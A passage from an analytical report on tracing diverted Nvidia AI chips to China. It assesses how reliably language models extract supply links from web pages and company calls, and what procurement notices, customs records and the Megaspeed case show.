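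A row can also match its source even when another source contradicts it. In February 2026, Cen and colleagues' dataset picked up 31 documents from 13 publishers about Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI. One cited a letter of intent for up to US$100 billion, and another reported that a deal for roughly US$20 billion was close. A row that matched either article would count as correct.

Köse and colleagues did test direction. To reconstruct the network of companies in the semiconductor industry, they started with 8,538 that had their own websites. They retrieved copies of those sites for 2015 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and kept pages on which one company linked to another's site. They ran about 200,000 pages through GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, for around US$130 in total.

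For each page, the model had to answer with a single digit. Codes 1 and 2 meant that one company supplied the other, with one code for each direction, and 3 meant a partnership with no clear supplier. Codes 4 and 5 meant that one company owned the other, again with one code for each direction. Code 0 meant that the text showed no relationship or was unclear. The scheme is crude, but it makes the model decide who supplied whom, and it makes errors easy to count.

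Several people then read 100 of the pages and made the same judgements. Köse and colleagues report a precision of 0.884, a recall of 0.704 and an accuracy of 0.790 for deciding whether a page described a relationship at all. Only one set of whole numbers fits all three figures:

| | Model found a relationship | Model found none |
|---|---|---|
| **People found a relationship** | 38 | 16 |
| **People found none** | 5 | 41 |

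The model was therefore right on 38 of the 43 pages where it reported a relationship. With so few pages, the true precision could be from about 76% to 95%. The separate score for type and direction implies that the model got both right on 35 of those 38 pages. This is encouraging for transfer records because it suggests that once a model has correctly identified a supply link, it can usually tell the seller from the buyer. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini and would probably do better.

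Scores like these hold only for text that resembles the test set. Arnold and colleagues' model for detecting AI involvement had an F-score of 0.95 after training (the F-score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When they checked 100 of the sentences it had picked out of the web documents, only 64 named a Chinese organisation involved in AI. Their name-finding model found every organisation in a small test set from one of its training sources, but only 71% in a collection from elsewhere. Today's language models perform much better on unfamiliar text. Even so, a precision of 88% on the websites of chip companies does not reliably predict precision on Chinese tenders or Malaysian company filings, so a pipeline for detecting chip diversion would need to be tested on each.

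### What the software misses

A check of extracted rows can't measure recall, however large the sample, but Cen and colleagues offer one indirect argument that their coverage is good. In the AI-model part of their network, companies' ties are as concentrated as if about 28 equally active companies shared them all. The search started from 36 model developers, and they take a figure below 36 as a sign of fairly complete coverage. This seems backwards, because missing hundreds of minor companies would make the network look more concentrated and so lower the figure.

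Köse and colleagues report recall only for relationships that appear on the pages they tested. People saw a relationship on 54 of the 100 pages, and the model found 38 of those, or 70%. They had told the model to return 0 whenever it was in doubt, which protects precision but lowers recall.

Even 70% is probably too high for recall. Köse and colleagues balanced their sample so that pages with no identified relationship would not dominate it. They must have done this before anyone had read the pages, so they presumably relied on the model's own answers. This doesn't distort precision, but it inflates recall because it removes many of the pages where the model reported no relationship, which contain most of its misses. If the model had reported a relationship on only 100 of every 1,000 pages, then at the rates in the table, about 88 of those reports would be right, and the model would have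 missed about 250 relationships on the other 900 pages. Recall would then be about 26%. The paper doesn't give the real proportion, so the true recall is unknown.

A comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, gets closer to recall in the world outside the pages. The two datasets had 493 companies in common. Among these, S&P listed 3,031 supply links and the web network had 1,692, with 380 in both. Köse and colleagues point out that this overlap is 2.3 times what chance would produce, given how many links each company has, and that 78% of their links are absent from S&P. Both points are fair, although some of the 78% must be extraction errors. Read in the other direction, the same numbers mean that the web network contained only one in eight of the links in S&P. (S&P's data go back to 1996, so a comparison limited to recent links might be kinder.)

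The overlap was also smaller for less connected companies. The web network contained 15% of S&P's links between two companies in the dense core of the industry, 11% of those between a core company and a peripheral one, and 9% of those between two peripheral companies. A reseller that diverts chips is much more likely to be on the periphery than in the core.

Köse and colleagues also compared the links between companies with two international datasets of official trade statistics. They added up the links by country, weighted by company revenue. The totals had a correlation of 0.64 with the OECD's tables and 0.61 with a database called BACI, where 1 would be a perfect match. This gives some support for the overall shape of the network but is weak evidence that individual links are correct. Big economies have companies with big revenues and also trade a lot, so even a partly wrong set of links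 might produce a decent correlation. They calculated a chance baseline for the S&P comparison but report none for the trade data.

### Companies that say nothing about export controls

The other test concerns export controls themselves. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used language models to read about 1.2 million documents, consisting of analysts' research reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with analysts. According to the paper's 2025 version, the models first used a short prompt to flag documents that discussed tariffs, sanctions, export controls or similar policies. They then used a longer prompt to fill in about 55 fields, such as which country imposed the policy, which products it affected and how the company responded.

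The models recorded a response only if the company itself attributed it to the policy. If executives mentioned both export controls and a bigger research budget, the budget counted only if they connected the two. This rule suits the study's purpose of approximating a survey of companies. In the study, Chinese firms targeted by export controls often report spending more on research, and some Chinese technology firms report buying chips from South Korea, Vietnam and Malaysia instead. Nothing in the study suggests that these chips were diverted, but such remarks could help an investigator decide where to look.

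Clayton and colleagues tested the models' reliability by trying 20 versions of the prompt and three models. The answers barely depended on the wording or the model. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so people also read 500 randomly chosen documents from 2025 and judged whether each company was affected by tariffs. The three models in this test agreed on 94% of the documents, and on those their precision against the human readers was 97% and their recall 89%. Where the models disagreed, one of them found only three of the 21 companies that people considered affected. Clayton and colleagues used the human answers to correct their estimate of the share of firms affected by tariffs in 2025, raising it from 37% to 44%.

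The human check covered tariffs but not export controls, and the tariff results can't be used to judge the models' accuracy on export controls. In 2025 a large share of companies were talking about tariffs, whereas the models flagged export controls in only about 0.6% of company-quarters for most firms. On tariffs, the models raised false alarms in about 2% of the documents in which people saw no effect. At that rate, false alarms on export controls would outnumber all the export-control flags in the data. The false-alarm rate for export controls must therefore be different, and nobody has measured it.

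Clayton and colleagues checked the export-control flags against the US Commerce Department's export-control lists, where they found 100 Chinese companies. The models had flagged 25% of these companies at least once, compared with 6.7% of other Chinese companies. The researchers treat this ratio of 3.7 as a sign that the measure works, and it is. But the models never flagged the other 75 listed companies. Some of their calls may date from before the listing, some of the companies may not have depended on American goods, and the models no doubt missed a few mentions. Still, many probably did not mention export controls, although the US government had already published their names.

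Executives might also slant what they say on the calls. To check, Clayton and colleagues compared the earnings calls with analysts' reports and found similar patterns in both. This is good evidence against spin in how companies describe their responses, but weaker evidence against concealment, because analysts get much of their information from the companies they cover and can't report a purchase they never hear about. The researchers also found that companies in heavily sanctioned countries such as Russia drop out of the earnings-call data altogether. For those countries, they used analysts' reports on whole sectors, which can show an industry shifting towards Chinese suppliers but not which company bought what from whom.

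### Small, short-lived and merged companies

Several design choices in these studies remove the companies that matter most for diversion. Köse and colleagues kept only websites that appeared fairly consistently in the archive, such as those present three years in a row. To check whether this had distorted the network, they rebuilt it with every site that appeared in at least two years. The new version had 1,128 more companies but only 12% more links, and they reasonably concluded that the filter had done little harm to their picture of the industry. Those 1,128 poorly connected companies would be a good starting point for a search for shell companies.

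Requiring a web link between two companies has a similar effect. The network leaves out a distributor that names a customer without linking to the customer's site, and it leaves out any company with no website. Fewer than half of the roughly 21,000 semiconductor companies that Köse and colleagues first identified had their own website listed in the business database the study used.

Gaps in the archive can also be arbitrary. Apparently because of a technical fault, Common Crawl had no usable pages from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Köse and colleagues noticed the gap and collected TSMC's press releases and news pages separately. TSMC's absence was obvious because the company is so important to the chip industry, but they would probably not have noticed a missing server reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

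Another problem is that Köse and colleagues treat all companies that share a web domain as one, so every Samsung subsidiary becomes samsung.com. They then divide each company's links among countries according to where it earns its revenue. This works tolerably for national totals but not for export controls, because it hides any server that moves from a group's Malaysian subsidiary to its Chinese one. The network also contains no quantities, contract values or reliable dates for when a relationship began and ended.

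### Deals whose parties want silence

Test results are good enough to justify automating the extraction of links that companies state openly. A now outdated model could read an industry's websites for the price of a dinner. Roughly nine in ten of the relationships it reported were correct, and most of the supply links it found were missing from a leading commercial database. The weak point is recall, even for companies with nothing to hide.

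Automated extraction finds fewer supply links when companies keep their deals quiet. Fukada and Mizuno explain that web text works so well because a link can become public from several sides. The supplier may boast of a major customer, the customer may publish a list of partners, a local government may announce a project, or the trade press may report it. If the supplier and the customer both keep quiet, the government and the press are also less likely to mention the deal, because officials and reporters learn about most deals from the companies involved. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each of the four mentions a deal 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the two companies say nothing and the government and the press therefore each hear of the deal only 5% of the time, the chance drops to 1 −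 0.95², or about 10%.

A stronger model would recover more of the relationships described on the pages that Köse and colleagues collected, but it couldn't recover those the pages leave out. They found a sharp drop in links between Chinese and American companies in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to trade restrictions that pushed the two countries' supply chains apart. That probably explains much of the drop, but some companies may have only stopped disclosing their links. The data include only what companies put on their websites, so a company that stopped trading with a Chinese customer would look the same as one that removed the customer's name and kept trading.

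Comparing such a network with a commercial database also cannot show what share of hidden deals the network captures. S&P compiles its links largely from financial disclosures and company filings, so its overlap with the web network shows how often two sets of disclosed links agree. If the web network contains one in eight of the links that companies were willing or obliged to disclose, it presumably contains a much smaller share of the links they concealed, but none of the five studies provides a way to measure that share.

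People who divert chips rarely hide every step. A cloud company in Malaysia may announce a large purchase of servers because the purchase looks lawful and the publicity attracts customers. Software of the kind tested here should be able to extract that sale, with the correct seller and buyer, if it finds the page. Both parties to the onward shipment to China have reason to conceal it. Evidence of that shipment is more likely to come from an end user who has to put a request in writing, such as a Chinese university that must publish a call for bids to buy a server.

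## Chinese procurement notices

Public bodies in China normally have to advertise what they want to buy and announce who won the contract, so that suppliers can compete and officials find it harder to favour their friends. Universities, research institutes and local governments post these *procurement notices* on the official China Government Procurement Network or their own websites. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also publishes notices for many unclassified purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) connects this openness to a policy of bringing civilian companies into a defence industry that state-owned firms have long dominated.

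A supplier can't price a server without knowing its components, so a buyer who wants American chips has a practical reason to name them in a public notice. Because private companies don't have to publish procurement notices, the notices contain little information about the Chinese internet companies that probably use most of the country's AI chips.

### What a notice contains

One purchase can produce several documents. A buyer may first announce that it intends to buy something, then publish a call for bids with technical requirements, and finally announce the winner. Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, gives examples of the first and last of these. In July 2024, the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced only that it intended to buy servers with H100s. In the same month, Tsinghua University announced a contract for H800s,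 listing the winning bidder, the memory of each chip and a delivery deadline of ten working days after signing.

The military award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected name the winner and, in most cases, up to three bidders. About 73% also give the contract's value. Calls for bids usually contain more technical detail but can't name a supplier, because nobody has won yet.

Even an award notice can omit the manufacturer's brand and the quantity bought. Under a June 2026 contract, the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan paid a Tianjin company 148,500 yuan (about US$22,000), according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The centre has been on the US Entity List since 2021, so it needs a licence to receive American technology, which the US government usually refuses. The notice listed two items, "RTX5090" (an Nvidia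 graphics card) and "DGXSPark" (an Nvidia desktop AI computer), but the brand field contained the supplier's own brand and the quantity was "one batch". A transfer record based on this notice would include the supplier, recipient, date and price, but not the quantity, although the batch must have been small at that price.

### Recognising a restricted chip

A model name is the easiest clue, but similar names can cover chips with different legal status. Nvidia makes versions of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, with a "D" in the name, and Radio Free Asia could not tell whether Jinan had bought one of those or the restricted original. The DGX Spark is on general sale in China. Radio Free Asia treats both products as off limits to a buyer on the Entity List, which may be too strict. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), companies in China can lawfully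 sell such buyers some Nvidia products if they were made outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and contain few controlled inputs.

When a notice has no model name, its technical requirements may identify the chip. In late 2025, several Chinese universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Those figures match Nvidia's H200, whereas Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes and about 1.8 terabytes a second. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this comparison for tenders from at least seven institutions. Some of the other tenders named the H20 but required more performance than an H20 can deliver.

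The memory specified in a notice can help identify a chip, but it can also mislead. Nvidia has made an H20 with 141 gigabytes, the same as the H200, so a requirement for computing speed would be stronger evidence of an H200. Memory can't distinguish an A100 from an A800, because they differ only in the speed of their links to other chips. The method will also become less reliable as Chinese chips improve. Huawei, for example, has announced one with 144 gigabytes.

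The supplier's identity is a much weaker clue. The Wire China compared Nvidia's online directory of partners with a database of Chinese procurement records and found that at least 23 of the more than 120 partners in China had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and one partner said that none of its contracts did.

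### CSET's military records

CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2021 test on Chinese AI companies, was reading military purchase records before the October 2022 chip controls. Its policy brief *Silicon Twist* reported that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. The brief recommended that the US government collect more such open-source material.

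By 2025, CSET had automated most of the reading. McFaul and colleagues searched military award notices from 2023 and 2024 for Chinese keywords to find those that might concern AI. They then classified each notice twice, once by checking its title against a second set of keywords and once with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They accepted the classification if both methods agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. The model also extracted the winner, the bidders and the amounts from the 2,857 notices that remained, and people checked a subset of its work. The published method does not include an error rate.

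McFaul and colleagues set out to map the PLA's AI suppliers, and their filters suit that purpose better than a search for chips. The first keyword list includes the Chinese for "graphics processor" and "dedicated chip" but no Nvidia model names, so it could miss a notice that mentioned only an "A100 server". The second list includes words as broad as "server" and "data", so agreement between the keywords and the model is sometimes weak confirmation. They also excluded medical projects, which would rule out a tender like the one for eight H200s from the PLA Air Force Medical University in August 2025, which appears in a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

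Relying on award notices was also a limitation, since most technical details are in the calls for bids. CSET then studied thousands of these calls from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026). Two months later, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported hundreds of military requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In one, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Their article does not explain how they searched for or checked these requests, and they say the documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

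### WireScreen's count

The largest published collection of military chip requests comes from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analyzes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. It identifies a network of 374 suppliers, from large listed distributors to firms with one employee. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

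Accounts of the study give different totals for requests that named a chip. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) gives "more than 500", Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* gives "some 500", and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* gives 540. These are almost certainly the same count, rounded differently. WireScreen's own figure is "more than 540", and its totals for the A100 and A800 add up to 247, which is consistent with The Wire China's statement that nearly half the requests were for those chips.

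The New York Times and WireScreen differ more in how they describe what they counted than in their numbers. The New York Times counts requests for Nvidia chips by name or technical specification, while WireScreen counts records that name a specific accelerator (a chip for AI and similar work). The four models above account for at most 322 of the 540 records, so at least 218 name only other chips. WireScreen does not identify those chips in its announcement or say how many needed a licence.

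One purchase can account for several of the 540 records. For example, a buyer might publish a call for bids, a notice that no supplier was found, a second call and an award announcement. The period also begins well before the chip controls, and the announcement doesn't separate A100 records dated before October 2022 from later ones. It does place the 70 A800 records within the roughly twelve months when that chip was legal to export to China.

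WireScreen's announcement describes the company's tools for tracing ownership in some detail, but it doesn't explain how software selected and read the 3,800 records. It says nothing about what people checked, except that the study develops 20 purchases as detailed cases. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such records are revealing, which is a reason to want the method published but not to dismiss the findings. The Wire China's study of Nvidia partners isn't fully independent confirmation, because it used WireScreen's procurement database.

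### C4ADS and bundled contracts

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, has searched civilian notices as well. In 2024, C4ADS and The New York Times reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. C4ADS identified 12 state-affiliated buyers, some of them on the Entity List. It doesn't describe its software, but reading 100,000 documents at two minutes each would take one person almost two years, so it presumably used a keyword search for most of the sorting and had people read the results.

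The organisation's next study, C4ADS (2026), covered 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth US$1.7 million. It also examined shipments through Southeast Asia. C4ADS again did not say how much of the searching was automated or how people checked the matches.

Many of the 56 chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars. This bundling can hide a chip from a search. In late 2022, a PLA signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan, and The Wire China reports that it required the contractor to deliver four Nvidia workstations. Software that checked only titles would have discarded the notice as a building project.

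Bundling also makes it hard to count the chips in contracts that the search does find. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a C4ADS fact sheet on the same study, lists four examples. One is an awarded contract for four A100s, which is easy to count. Another is for "1 lot" of networking, storage and server equipment for a Peking University hospital, and a third is for a facial-recognition server with no chip named. The fourth mentions two A800s, but the university had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume. That is probably true of chips ordered, but fewer than the reported "at least 56" may have been delivered, and the fact sheet doesn't make clear whether that total includes tenders still awaiting an award.

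The value of the chips is uncertain for a similar reason. If the contracts were worth millions of dollars each, US$1.7 million can only be the chips' share, which someone had to work out. That amount comes to about 213,000 yuan a chip. Purchases from 2026 in which buyers paid for chips and apparently little else offer a rough comparison. They come from *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records.

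| Buyer | Purchase | Price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 | 80,800 |

C4ADS's average is well above the prices of the A100 and A800, the only AI chips in its examples that clearly needed a licence and had stated quantities. Either the 56 included a good number of more powerful chips, or some of the money went on other equipment.

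### From a request to a chip

A request shows only that a buyer wanted a chip, and some buyers never got one. The New York Times reports that after the 2022 and 2023 export controls, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of American AI hardware and had to readvertise them in another form. A repeated request can therefore be evidence that the controls were working.

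Later notices sometimes show whether an attempt to obtain chips succeeded. In *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* (June 2026), Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities seeking H200s, but could not determine whether any had obtained them and found no evidence of export violations. One was Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose cybersecurity school wanted to rent access. Baptista later reported that this school had awarded two contracts in January 2026, each for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s.

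An award is better evidence than a request because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista. This makes an empty promise less likely, but the check happens before delivery, so it does not confirm that the chips arrived. The prices in the table offer some further support. Two buyers in different cities paid nearly the same for an A100, and the more powerful chips cost more, as they would if the suppliers had real goods to sell.

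Published accounts differ on how much an award proves. WireScreen's announcement states that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. John Costello, who wrote the report, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. But the Times and The Wire China both note that the records do not document final delivery.

Costello's claim is fairly convincing for the collection as a whole, but too strong for any single record. If each of 20 awards independently had only a one-in-five chance of leading to a delivery, the chance that none did would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Public buyers would also be unlikely to keep awarding contracts for years if suppliers never delivered. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that some restricted chips reached military buyers, although the notices can't establish which ones or how many. Other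 text can provide evidence about individual buyers. For example, Bloomberg found that several blacklisted institutions state on their own websites that they use older Nvidia chips.

A restricted chip delivered to a Chinese buyer may still have entered China lawfully. In April 2024, Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders and found that ten Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, according to a summary by investingLive. The sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers, and Reuters said in *China acquired US restricted Nvidia AI chips* that it could not determine whether they were selling old stock. Nvidia replied that the products had been exported and were widely available before the restrictions, and that the tenders did not indicate that any partner had broken the rules.

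That reply is more plausible for some chips than for others. An A100 that a university bought in 2024 could well have entered China before the first controls in October 2022, and an A800 before the second round in October 2023. Old stock is a poor explanation for the H100, which Nvidia had barely begun shipping when the first controls arrived, and it can't explain the H200, which came out after the second round. Since early 2026, however, it has been possible to import the H200 into China lawfully. The two that Northwestern Polytechnical bought in October 2026 may have entered under a licence for another customer. Even then, the sale to the university would probably have been diversion, because the new policy did not lift the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List.

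Some buyers seek remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves. A Reuters review of more than 50 tenders, published by the Taipei Times (2024), found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips or AI models through cloud services. US rules did not prohibit this at the time. If the rented servers are in China, someone must have brought the chips there, but Baptista found little information in the records about where the servers were or where the processors came from. A count of notices that mention an A100 may therefore mix purchases of chips with purchases of computing time.

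### Nvidia's argument about scale

By 2026, Nvidia's main reply was that the purchases were small. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China has millions of domestic chips to spare. Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew about the purchases.

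The figure of "a few dozen" seems too low given the records, unless most of the requests failed. The A100 alone appears in 177 records, and one request from a PLA laboratory was for 16 H100s. Nvidia is right that the quantities are far too small to train a leading AI model, but a research laboratory doesn't need 100,000 chips. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics pointed out that one server with eight chips is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for military use.

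These notices also capture little of the trade. C4ADS counted 56 chips in six and a half months, while CNAS estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. One large order could change the count substantially. The Reuters report carried by LexisNexis cites a tender for 48 servers, from a company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu, as an example of projects that wanted the H200 in bulk. At eight chips per server, that would be 384 chips, nearly seven times C4ADS's total.

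### Vaguer notices

Notices have become less informative since the controls began. WireScreen reports that military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which makes the purchase look domestic. Costello told The New York Times that the military also lowered some technical requirements and bought through channels that obscured its role. Some records omit the buyer's name, which The Wire China says usually indicates a sensitive state organisation.

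A university that wants an H200 may call it a "domestic chip" in a procurement notice because it fears American investigators or because it wants to satisfy its own government. Beijing wants public bodies to buy Chinese technology, and many of the military notices that McFaul and Bresnick read require it. According to Trivium China, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that China had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement catalogue.

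This makes trends hard to interpret. If fewer notices name the H100 next year, buyers may have given up on it, switched to Huawei or stopped naming it. In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, one of the Jamestown studies, Cheung concludes from procurement records that the controls were a meaningful constraint until January 2026. That may be true, but to be confident of it, a researcher would need to examine requests that describe chips by specification as well as those that name them.

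Many buyers still name the chip in their procurement notices. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026, and Northwestern Polytechnical published its purchase of H200s on its own website. Northwestern Polytechnical's notice listed the supplier as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a small firm for which Reuters could not find contact details. The firm did not get the H200s from Nvidia, and the notice does not identify who sold them to it or which border they crossed.

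## Shipping records and company registers

The paper trail for Northwestern Polytechnical's H200s stops at a small Chinese supplier. Customs records can sometimes show earlier stages of a chip's route, because someone has to declare goods that legally cross a border. Company registers can then help identify who owns the exporting and importing firms.

### What a shipping record contains

An importer or exporter, or an agent acting for it, files a customs entry with the authorities. A bill of lading comes from the carrier. It names the sender, the receiver (called the *consignee*) and the ports, and describes the cargo, but it normally omits the price. Suppose that Tamarin delivered the invented Bright Ridge order in four equal parts. One of the Malaysian customs entries might look like this:

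| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 18 June 2025 |
| Importer | Bright Ridge Cloud |
| Foreign supplier | Tamarin Systems, Singapore |
| Tariff code | 8471.50 |
| Description of goods | GPU SERVER 8X H200 141GB |
| Quantity | 16 sets |
| Gross weight | 2,300 kg |
| Declared value | US$5,000,000 |

The tariff code does little to help analysts find AI chips. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers in general, so a US$800 office machine can have the same code as a US$312,500 server. Traders often enter loose GPU boards under 8473.30, which also covers parts and accessories for other computers. In a record listing 16 sets, only the free-text description identifies the chip as the H200 and shows, with "8X", that each set contains eight, for a total of 128.

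Codes are more useful for national totals. Taiwan exported US$3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Malaysia was also building many data centres, which may explain some of this sharp rise, and a national total doesn't identify individual buyers.

If the description is only "computer equipment", the value and weight can help identify the goods. An ordinary office computer does not cost US$312,500 or weigh 140 kilograms. But a dishonest trader can falsify those fields too. *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) mentions American cases in which companies misdeclared shipments or relabelled the hardware.

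Governments differ in how much of this material they release. The United States releases the manifests of arriving ships but not those of aircraft, which carry a lot of expensive electronics. The investigations in this section use records from Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Indonesia. Records that name individual companies are much harder to obtain for Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, so investigators often can't trace goods beyond the last shipment out of Southeast Asia.

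Most investigators buy the records from data firms, which collect them and put them into a common format. The New York Times used ImportGenius for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, its October 2025 investigation of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Bloomberg's later figures for the same company came from Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator. The Times found roughly US$2 billion of Nvidia purchases, and Bloomberg found at least US$4.6 billion. The two investigations covered different periods, and possibly different countries, so both totals could be right. A shipment that is missing from such a database may still have taken place, because the vendor may lack the records for that port or month.

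### Matching an import to an export

In its September 2026 study, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about US$13.4 million, an average of US$268,000 each. That would buy about seven H100s at the price Shenzhen University paid, so a typical shipment was probably equivalent to one server.

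C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so the basic match is a record with a chip model in its goods description and a destination in Hong Kong or China. Such a record establishes one leg of the journey. To trace the chips further back, an analyst looks for an earlier record that lists the exporter as the importer, then checks whether the model and quantity agree and whether the dates are in a plausible order. Matching serial numbers would confirm that the chips are the same, but descriptions seldom include them. C4ADS does not specify in its summary how many of the 50 shipments it matched to an earlier import.

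In 2024, C4ADS described trade records that appeared to show a Vietnamese company importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. According to C4ADS, the same company sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. The shared company and product type are a good reason to investigate, but the servers sent to Beijing may have been different machines without restricted chips.

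All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of investigators who work from public sources, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth a total of US$642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam Technologies sent eight A100s to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. An electronics trade association linked Etron Vietnam to a website belonging to a Chinese group, Etron Global. The evidence explicitly identifies the chips and where they were sent, but the link between the two Etron companies rests on a web address. A shareholder record would strengthen it.

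Vietnamese customs officers don't enforce American export controls, so an exporter there may see little reason to lie to them about sending A100s to Hong Kong. If there was a false declaration, it probably came earlier, when someone told the original seller that the chips would stay in Vietnam. The 50 shipments are probably a poor sample of the whole trade, since they come from exporters who described their goods accurately.

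Trade data can occasionally reveal much larger cases. A Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis that GZERO Media summarises. At eight chips a server, that would be over 8,000 chips. An analyst could find such a case by looking for exporters whose ordinary business has nothing to do with servers, but this search would also turn up many honest trading firms.

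### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia. Its main customer is the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *MegaSpeed*, an entry in a review of cloud providers. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least US$4.6 billion and containing at least 136,000 chips. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which the US government did not allow to be sold to China. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) attributes these figures to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

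In late 2025, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request. It catalogued "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", according to Bloomberg (quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, 2026). That leaves about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips unaccounted for.

The US$4.6 billion figure is based on customs declarations. Customs entries for such hardware usually list servers or racks, which have to be converted into a chip count. This conversion is easy to get wrong with Blackwell products, because a GB300 "superchip" contains two GPUs and a full rack contains 72. However, the totals work out at about US$34,000 a chip, which is plausible for chips of these generations inside complete servers, so the count is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

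The 86,000 figure comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in finding the chips. There is also some reason to doubt the inspections. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, states that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

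It is also unclear what the 50,000 figure counts. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes it as the number of chips that Nvidia could not find. Stanciuc says that when Nvidia told officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 short. A gap between two sets of paperwork would be less suspicious than a gap between the number of chips imported and the number physically present. There may have been two gaps of similar size, or one of the summaries may be wrong.

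Several innocent explanations could account for part or all of the gap:

- Some chips may have arrived too late for the count. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about US$787 million, in November 2025 alone. If the 136,000 includes them, they could account for about a third of the gap.
- Others may have been in storage. Nanos and colleagues had been tracking a "massive buildout" by Megaspeed in Malaysia, and a company can easily receive servers before the building is ready.
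- A server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records.
- Megaspeed may have returned faulty hardware or sold some of it to another company in the region.

The true gap could also be larger, because the Malaysian and Indonesian data would not include anything imported by Megaspeed's Thai affiliate.

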